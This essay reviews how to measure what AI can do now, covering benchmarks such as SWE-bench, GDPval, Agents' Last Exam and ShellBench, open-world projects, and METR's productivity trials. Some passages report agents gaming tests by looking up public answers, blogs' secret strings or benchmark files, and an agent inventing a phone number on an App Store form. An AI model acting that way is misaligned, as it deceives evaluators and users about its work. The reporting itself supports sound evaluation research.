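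People can also easily make a forecast without noticing. A company that rules out AI for a ten-year project because today's models can't do the work has assumed that models still won't be able to do it in year nine. Martin's essay at Coyote Tracks includes the question "What if GPT-5 doesn't hallucinate less, it just hallucinates faster?" A question can't be wrong, but this one would have made a good prediction, because it includes a specific model and something to measure, and it could have been checked once GPT-5 was released.

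Defenders of the present-performance standard could borrow a stronger argument from Popper. He distinguished laws from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human societies are neither. He also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Progress in AI depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so a rising trend in performance isn't a law. The success rate that starts at 5% and doubles every year would reach 160% after five years, so at least that trend must end.

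But if nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can confidently forecast that AI is about to stall either, since that forecast assumes there won't be any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper did accept conditional predictions and regarded them as the normal kind in science. A forecaster could say that a model will pass the lease test by the end of 2027 if companies keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. If spending collapses, the forecast no longer applies. That is fair as long as the forecaster wrote down the condition at the start, rather than adding it after the deadline had passed.

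### Shifting standards

Sceptics can also make their claims untestable. "LLMs don't really understand language" is testable if the person who says it names a task that a model with real understanding could do and current LLMs can't. Suppose a model does that task a year later. If the sceptic then redefines real understanding, and would have done so whatever the task was, they are no longer making a claim about what models can do.

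The meaning of "AI" has shifted in this way before. *AI Is a Moving Goalpost*, by dandylyons, describes the word as a label for whatever software is most advanced at the time, which people stop using once the software becomes ordinary. In 1952 CBS used a computer called UNIVAC to forecast the American presidential election. It predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, which the network's statisticians found so implausible that they delayed reporting it. The forecast proved remarkably accurate. People presented the machine as a superintelligence then, but today most of us would call its program a statistical model.

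Sceptics sometimes have good reasons to change a standard. For example, they are right to ask for new test problems if a model has probably seen the existing ones in training, as GPT-4 probably had with the older programming problems. Popper allowed scientists to change their definitions if they then tested the theory again as if it were new, but he prohibited changing the meaning of a word without telling anyone. So a sceptic whose chosen test turns out to be too easy should admit that a model passed it, explain what was wrong with it, and choose another before the next model comes out.

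Enthusiasts change their standards too. chluebi describes supporters of AI who keep changing the scoring systems they use to measure intelligence, and critics who keep proposing harder ones. In chluebi's experience, both sides will switch arguments and even assumptions while still concluding that AI is good or bad. If someone predicted that AI would do a lawyer's job by now, and lawyers are still doing it, then answering doubters by pointing out how much AI helps lawyers changes the prediction, even though that help may be worth a lot of money.

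## Tests copied from real jobs, and single long projects

Marking real work is slow and expensive. To settle the forecast about leases, for example, somebody would have to collect 50 of them and hire two property lawyers to read them. AI researchers have therefore mostly compared models on benchmarks that a computer can mark. Over the past two years the best models have come close to full marks on many of these benchmarks, while Newport and others have seen them fail at ordinary office chores. In response, some researchers have made benchmarks out of jobs that professionals had already done, and others have given an agent one long project and studied closely what it did.

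### Why ordinary benchmarks fell short

SWE-bench is a prominent programming test in which a model gets a description of a bug from a public software project and has to write a fix. A program then runs a set of tests on the fix and records a pass or a fail. People care about the score only because they take it to mean that the model is good at software engineering, and a score can look objective without showing that. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the thing it is named after.

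One problem is that the bugs are real, so the answers are public. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of agents finding them, drawn from hundreds of logs (step-by-step records of what agents did during tests) and from other evaluators' findings. Some agents looked in a project's saved history and found a later version of the code, in which a human had fixed the bug. In cybersecurity tests, agents read people's blogs and found the secret strings they were supposed to capture. Others opened the benchmark's own files on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data.

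Even a pass earned without cheating may be worth less than it appears. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. The tests check that a fix works, but a maintainer also has to consider whether other programmers can read it and build on it.

Automatic marking can also reject correct work. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could gain marks by remembering old fixes. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

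Other tests have the same problem as SWE-bench. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in another set of software tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low, and an overly strict margin of error in a different test made Claude Opus 4.5's result too low by about as much. They also re-examined a test in which agents handle airline customer service, counting how often an agent succeeded five times out of five. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the published figures for the best agents nearly 50% too low.

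*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) gives reasons to expect benchmarks both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. When a task is specified precisely enough for a computer to mark, AI companies can train models on tasks just like it, and they increasingly do. Scores may then rise without much change in how the models handle messier work. On the other hand, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks is expensive to run, so evaluators keep the budget for each task small. If an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, nobody is there to help, and the benchmark records a failure that has little to do with the skill it is meant to test. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

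### Benchmarks made from jobs

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations in nine large industries. The Decoder reports that OpenAI started with the best-paid occupations in those industries and kept the ones in which at least 60% of the work isn't physical. OpenAI says the people who wrote the tasks had more than 14 years of experience on average. They based each of the 1,320 tasks on a real piece of work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

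*DAYJOB* (2026), a paper about a newer benchmark of professional work, reports that GDPval's graders considered 89% of the published tasks well specified. To mark an answer, experts compare a model's document with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better. A model that wins half of these comparisons is doing as well as the professionals, which is impressive, but the result doesn't establish whether a client could use either document, since both might be bad or both might be fine.

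The grading is also noisy. Under30CEO, a business site, reports that GDPval's human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A leaderboard on Mercor's *GDPval* page lists a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks, but people also often quote results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by an LLM. Two GDPval scores may not be comparable if different graders produced them.

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of about 250 projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate (the share of projects it completed acceptably) of 2.5%. A year later, *DAYJOB* still gave 2.5% as the best agent's current rate. The figure may have been fair to the agents of October 2025, but companies have since replaced them with much newer ones. Quoting it in late 2026 to show what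 AI does now is the mistake Drum complained about, even though the figure comes from real jobs.

#### Agents' Last Exam

For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley asked more than 250 professionals for finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. The group turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, compute legal fees from a billing register, or move a running cheetah from one video into another. The agent works on a virtual computer with the professionals' own software. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that the answers don't leak.

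Sun and colleagues use scripts instead of human judges wherever they can. Typically the script first checks for a fatal fault. For example, if an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine that would make the tool crash into something, the agent gets zero however accurate the rest is. If there is no such fault, the script scores the work by comparing it with the expert's version. An agent passes only if it gets full marks.

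The best system in the paper, OpenAI's programming agent Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gave 26.2% for the same system, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. Codex passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other system passed more than one. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach in roughly three quarters of the failures the researchers examined. Agents often didn't know the specialist software and wrote improvised scripts instead.

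These results went out of date within weeks. In mid-July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported 30.6% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. An archived leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on 147 public tasks. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9% on 122 tasks.

The scores of 24.0% and 45.9% aren't directly comparable, because the tasks changed. Opus 5.5 got 43.4% on the new version, five points more than on the old one, although GPT-5.6 Sol got about 30% on both. But the rise from 24.0% to 38.2% was measured on public sets of nearly the same size, which probably had most of their tasks in common. So agents improved a lot between the summer and the autumn, but it is less clear how much they improved after that. The order at the top of the new leaderboard means little, because Carbon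 passed 56 tasks, Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 53, and GPT-6 Astra passed 52.

#### GDPx and ShellBench

On 2 November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, published a benchmark called GDPx. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, trading, finance and law, and gives agents up to eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, puts Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since SemiAnalysis gives each field equal weight, Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% in the other nine.

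Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, so they stand to gain if those companies decide their models need more data on law and finance. This doesn't make the tasks unfair, and SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks the first time. Still, when 20 models all get zero in a field, it would be good to see an independent lawyer pass the same test under the same marking. The audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that some problems are hard only because the marking is wrong.

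ShellBench tests AI agents on everyday chores. Its makers, who include researchers from Hugging Face and Berkeley, drew on more than ten million anonymized interactions between people and agents. They put agents in a simulated environment with emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts, and ran every task three times. Leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT-6 Astra did best, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

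Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts. Some of the mistakes would be serious at home. Agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time, and in another task they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement, so grading only the result would have counted them as successes.

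### Why the scores differ so much

In late 2026, AI scored 12% on GDPx and over 60% on ShellBench, two tests of how well it does real work. Different models don't explain the gap, because all the scores in the table are for GPT-6 Astra. They come from Tamindir, Snorkel AI and Google's Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Expert assignments in 11 fields | 9.6% |
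| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |
| Android LLM Benchmark 2.0 | Android programming | 28.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professionals' past projects | 42.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software engineering with typed commands | 58.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Researchers' own workflows | 68.1% |

#### Choice of tasks

Benchmark designers want hard tests, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Sun and colleagues reserve their top tier for tasks on which most agents score zero. Low scores are therefore partly a result of designers choosing hard tasks, and when models catch up, designers choose harder ones.

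None of these scores is an average over everything that people in an occupation do. Researchers would have to sample tasks in proportion to how often they come up in a working week, and most weeks contain a lot of easy ones. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI companies to earn their early revenue elsewhere. ShellBench probably comes closest to a fair sample, since its tasks were developed from records of what people had asked agents to do, but those people had already chosen to use an agent.

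Scores on two tests of the same field can also differ widely. Every model got zero for law on GDPx, but Gemini 4 Argon got 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, another test of legal work. Surge AI points out a similar contrast for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model got 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 30.7% on GDP.pdf, which required it to work from the kinds of documents that insurance adjusters, doctors and bankers read every day.

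#### Missing context

SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting every detail the model needs into the prompt, when finding those details is often a large part of the job. In SemiAnalysis's own finance task, a fund is buying roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

This makes the task more realistic for a customer who wants to hand over a whole job. But another customer might pick out the ten files that matter and let the model do the rest. GDPval is closer to what that customer would get, if they count the time they spend choosing the files.

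#### The pass mark

The same run can suggest high or low capability, depending on whether partial success counts. GPT-6 Astra passed 28.0% of the Android tasks, but its average completion rate, which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution, was 82.2%. On Agents' Last Exam, Carbon's score rises from 45.9% to 77.4% with partial credit.

Both numbers can be useful. A programmer who gets an app that is 82% complete may finish it in an afternoon, which would be much better than starting from nothing. But the remaining part might be the hardest, or the programmer might spend longer finding the faults than they would have spent writing the app. Partial credit doesn't measure any of this, so researchers have to give people the unfinished work and time them.

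The stricter mark makes more sense when nobody will check the work. If an agent pays eight of your ten bills correctly and pays the other two twice, you wouldn't consider the job 80% successful. For the same reason, ShellBench's figure for three successes out of three is the relevant one for anyone who plans to let an agent handle their accounts unsupervised.

#### The harness

In Snorkel AI's results for MBABench, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in the Pi harness and 38.1% of the time in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, so which model is better depends on the harness.

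A model doesn't always do best in its own maker's software. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another company's programming tool. Still, Sun and colleagues estimate that results varied about three times as much between models as between well-made harnesses. UA.News reports that the model also generally mattered more than the harness on ShellBench, but that the harness made more difference to the stronger models.

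This is awkward for the present-performance standard, which applies to products as people get them. ShellBench didn't test the companies' consumer assistants, such as Claude Duet. SemiAnalysis did run each model with its safety filters on and, where possible, in its maker's own harness. It says the filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra would have come first if the three fields where the filters were active had been excluded. A customer who wants help with biology needs the filtered score, even if it understates what the model can do.

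Not every model on these leaderboards is deployed. At the time of the GDPx results, Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams, according to Tamindir. If that was still true in late November, the best result on Agents' Last Exam from a publicly available model was 43.4%.

Under30CEO recommends that a business choose five of its own real tasks, give each AI vendor the same messy files that a new employee would get, and mark the results by its own standard. This avoids most of the problems above, since the business chooses the tasks, the context and the pass mark, and tests the actual product. But five tasks is a very small sample, and an agent that failed all five might still succeed at 45% of such work.

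### Single long projects

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a test in which an agent gets a long, messy project and researchers study how it went. They describe five dimensions that distinguish these from benchmarks:

- Openness: the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sealed-off copy.
- Complexity and duration: the project would take a person days or weeks, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
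- Number of tasks: there is only one, or a few, so that people can look closely at each.
- Human intervention: people may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: researchers mainly read the logs, instead of calculating one score from many runs.

A project doesn't need all five. Claude's attempt to play a Pokémon game, which included about 80 hours stuck in one cave, took place in a closed environment, but it counts because it was a single long task that people followed in detail. When Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, the setting was real, but the aim was to fix the browser rather than to find out what the agents could do. Kapoor and colleagues count such work as an evaluation only if someone publicly and systematically documents the agent's role.

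#### An iPhone app

For their own first project, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They already knew that agents could write simple programs, but wanted to see whether one could get through the bureaucracy of certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness that anyone can install. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub, and told it that this was an evaluation and that it could ask for help.

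In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000, including $25 to develop and submit the app. Almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to look every five minutes. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganized its checks without being told to, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

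People stepped in five times. Four of these were unavoidable because Apple requires a human for some steps, the researchers had insisted on approving the release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault because it had lost track of where its login details were. It found another way to get access after a person prompted it. A benchmark might have recorded any of the five as a failure.

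When the researchers later reviewed the logs, they also discovered that the agent had invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Nobody would have learned this from the result. Earlier in the same run, the agent had asked for help when it needed login details. The researchers suspect they encouraged the invention by telling the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple's reviewers let the number through, along with a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors.

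The project meets the present-performance standard better than most benchmarks do, because the model was commercially available, the harness was free, and Apple's reviewers were doing their normal job. But it wasn't quite a real task. Nobody had wanted a breathing app for its own sake, so there was no client to complain about the sound switch. Apple also never asked for changes, so the researchers didn't find out how the agent would have handled a rejection.

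#### Other projects

People can disagree about whether an agent succeeded at building a large piece of software even after they have seen the result. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It took two weeks and about $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those of GCC, the usual free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. The first entry in its public list of faults is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the short program that beginners usually write first.

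Enthusiasts admired the compiler because experts would have needed months to write one, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues think the evaluators should have said beforehand what they were measuring, and they recommend that everyone who runs such a project do so, for much the same reason that a forecaster should name the threshold in advance.

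Work goes more smoothly when there is an original to copy. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet company, worked with an AI model for about a week to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, at a cost of about $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's functions and built websites 4.4 times faster. Programmers who port software can check the new version against the old one at every step, which isn't possible in most projects. The engineer also worked alongside the AI, so the result doesn't show what it would have done alone.

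An agent doing research has no original to copy. Suppose it gets its research question from a paper that human researchers have written but not yet published. It might build and run all the experiments without help, which would pass any test that required only that. The researchers could still reject the agent's paper, perhaps because the experiments didn't support the conclusion. They would be unusually good judges because they had worked on the same question. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the need for such expertise limits who can run and interpret these evaluations.

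Live settings can also expose weaknesses that a designer might not think to test for. When Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, customers talked it into giving away stock. After changes, the shop made a weekly profit. A simulated shop has only the customers its designers imagined, so a good result there may lack external validity, meaning it may not hold elsewhere.

### Averages and best cases

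Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need hundreds of tasks only to measure an agent's average performance. To find out what agents can do at their best, the money is better spent on one serious attempt, with people there to remove incidental obstacles. Their app is good evidence that a publicly available system can get a simple program into the App Store with very little help.

A single success is poor evidence of how often a model would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's results may vary more between runs than results vary between agents, so nobody should use such projects to rank models. They suggest repeating the attempt where money allows and reporting the success rate for a given budget. Selection is also a risk, because the people who run these projects choose them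 and are often the only ones who write them up, with little independent checking. Some publish embarrassing results, as with the Pokémon game and the shop, but nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported.

An average over many tasks is better for estimating how dependable an agent is, but only on work like the work in the test. Codex scored 24.0% overall on Agents' Last Exam, with 38.1% on the easiest tier and zero on the hardest, so the tier scores are much more useful than the overall figure to a user who knows which kind of job they have. A low average also isn't evidence that AI can't do a job. Despite the zeros for law on GDPx, a model can do nearly half the tasks in another legal test.

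Benchmarks are also more useful for measuring change, because researchers can give the same tasks to each new model. An open-world evaluation is hard to repeat fairly even a year later, partly because the internet will have changed. Kapoor and colleagues have published the logs of their app project, so a future agent with the same assignment might find and follow them. But designers can keep a benchmark the same only until the answers leak or the best models pass everything. Each time they replace tasks, they have to test the old models again or lose the comparison.

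A single success can be enough to act on when failures are cheap. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about their results four weeks before publishing because they worried about spam. Setting up their agent took about eight hours of work and $50 in computing costs, which a spammer would have to spend only once. If the agent could then submit apps at $25 each, the spammer might not mind having most of them rejected. A small business that wants one good app for its customers would care much more about a rejection, and would also need features such as the sound switch to work.

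## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Researchers have to measure how long people take with and without AI to find out whether an agent's unfinished app saves a programmer any time.

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who can use AI, or on which tasks. Without randomization, programmers who use AI may differ in skill from those who don't, or have different work to do, and even a single programmer will tend to use AI for the jobs that suit it. Over enough tasks, random assignment gives both sides similar proportions of hard and easy ones, so any large difference in average time probably comes from the AI. Researchers call this difference uplift.

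A model's success rate when working alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. A model that can't fix a bug may still save a programmer an hour by finding the right file. But checking the work of a model that can fix most bugs may take an expert longer than fixing them without it.

Early trials found large productivity gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes one in which Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a web server, and AI made them 55.8% more productive. In three others, Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers and found that those with AI completed 26% more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. But a basic web server is a standard exercise, so the model had probably seen many like it in training. And if AI leads people to divide the same job into smaller tasks, they can complete more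 tasks without doing more work.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

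Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR asked them to split up anything longer than two hours. For each task, a random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI. Because they had already defined the tasks, splitting up a job afterwards couldn't make AI look better. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They noted how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

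The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2% to 39% longer.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. They warned that AI might speed people up a lot on a small new project or in code they didn't know.

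There is little sign that the developers were slowed down because they were new to Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These comparisons involve very few people, though, and Becker and colleagues accepted that better elicitation might have produced a speed-up.

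The slowdown also doesn't mean that the models couldn't do the work. In early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet by themselves could often get the main part of such tasks right, but left out things like documentation and test code. The projects wouldn't accept code without these, so somebody still had to add them.

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and critics have questioned the statistics. Recht (2025), in *are developers finally out of a job*, objected that the trial breaks a standard assumption of randomized comparisons, that what happens to one unit doesn't affect the others. The units were tasks, and each developer did some with AI allowed and some without. A developer who spent the morning correcting an agent's code may be slower without AI in the afternoon. Recht pointed out that the result therefore depends on a statistical model, which adjusts for how long each developer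 expected a task to take. But the adjustment made the slowdown smaller. Without it, tasks took 34% longer with AI, partly because the random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks.

A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated the effect of AI if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. Repeats of the trial could then find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, even if AI made no progress. METR's trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these 16 people down, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

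### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time, but they were wrong about how much difference AI made. This may be because a developer who spends 71 minutes on a task with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken an hour without it.

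This is a serious problem for anyone who judges what AI can do now from their experience of using it. The developers were experts using released tools on real tasks from their own projects, and their estimate was still 39 percentage points too favourable. Shumer's account of perfect apps and Glyph's account of a terrible experience are impressions of the same kind. The error in METR's trial favoured AI, but someone who remembers a frustrating afternoon with Claude Code also doesn't know how long the work would have taken without it.

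People can also overrate a model that has helped them. Wiles and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants at BCG, a large consulting firm, whose jobs didn't involve writing code. One group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and some training in prompting it. The other got training in using Google and technical question-and-answer sites. According to HeadTopics' *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は 使わない人材との能力差、BCG約500人で検証 Nature系列誌*, a Japanese report on the trial, the ChatGPT group did better on all three kinds of data-science task. Afterwards, they were also more likely than the other group to expect GPT-4 to solve problems it couldn't.

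### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

METR reports the change in time as

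$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1,$$

so a minus sign means that people were faster with AI. The results from METR (2026) are in the table, with the effect on a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
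| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" refers to an estimated time saving, but it is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, presumably misread it this way when it said the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that read the sign correctly but presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference.

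### The missing tasks

METR worried most about the work that never entered the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because it would be so painful if random assignment ruled AI out. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

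To see how withholding affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, six would still take an hour and the other four would take 15 minutes each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Without AI | With AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 600 minutes | 420 minutes | −30% |
| The six, and one that AI helps | 420 minutes | 375 minutes | −11% |
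| Only the six | 360 minutes | 360 minutes | 0% |

AI is equally useful to the developer in every row. Random assignment can't correct the estimate, because it happens after the developer has decided which tasks to submit. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

Some developers also gave up on tasks after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This is worse because it can make the comparison unfair even for the submitted tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look quicker than it is.

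METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved about 6% of the time over the whole sample, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that AI had helped most, which gave an overall saving of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI and didn't offer the figure as a best guess. But it could be too low, because it relies on tasks that people were willing to risk doing by hand. Developers were withholding jobs like one that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 90%.

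Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had started an agent on it and done something unrelated while they waited. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents at once.

### Asking people, and reading their transcripts

If people won't work without AI, researchers can ask them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

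Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may barely need one. Faster work by individuals also doesn't necessarily raise a company's output.

There are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to answer. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or they may have given it too much weight. The respondents' answers were mostly consistent with each other, but so were those of the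 16 developers, who were wrong both before and after they did the work.

Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's first trial was running in March 2025 and found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and was about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the slowdown is a reason to be cautious about the reported doubling.

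In another study, METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An LLM estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The person with the highest savings ran an average of more than two agents at once.

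METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit, partly because the transcripts include only work that people chose to give to Claude. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the whole day. The second trial had the opposite bias because it was missing many of the tasks that AI helps with most. The true gain for people like these probably lies in the very wide range between the two results.

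### Results about old tools

Careful trials take time, and AI companies keep releasing models while the trials run. METR published its first trial in July 2025, using data from February to June, and by early 2026 it believed that developers were probably getting more help from AI than that result suggested. The BCG trial was well designed and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, but it tested GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which few people would now choose.

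The first trial measured the 19% slowdown among programmers in early 2025, so it may not hold for the tools available in late 2026. Becker and colleagues said in the original paper that their result didn't rule out a speed-up from later models. Anyone who claims that newer tools do better still needs evidence, and the second trial provides only weak evidence. The first trial's finding about self-reports may hold for longer, because a new model doesn't obviously improve people's ability to judge their own speed.

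METR has considered several ways to get better data. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to give up AI completely. Or it could give everyone the same task.

In November 2026, METR ran a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing model extra training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

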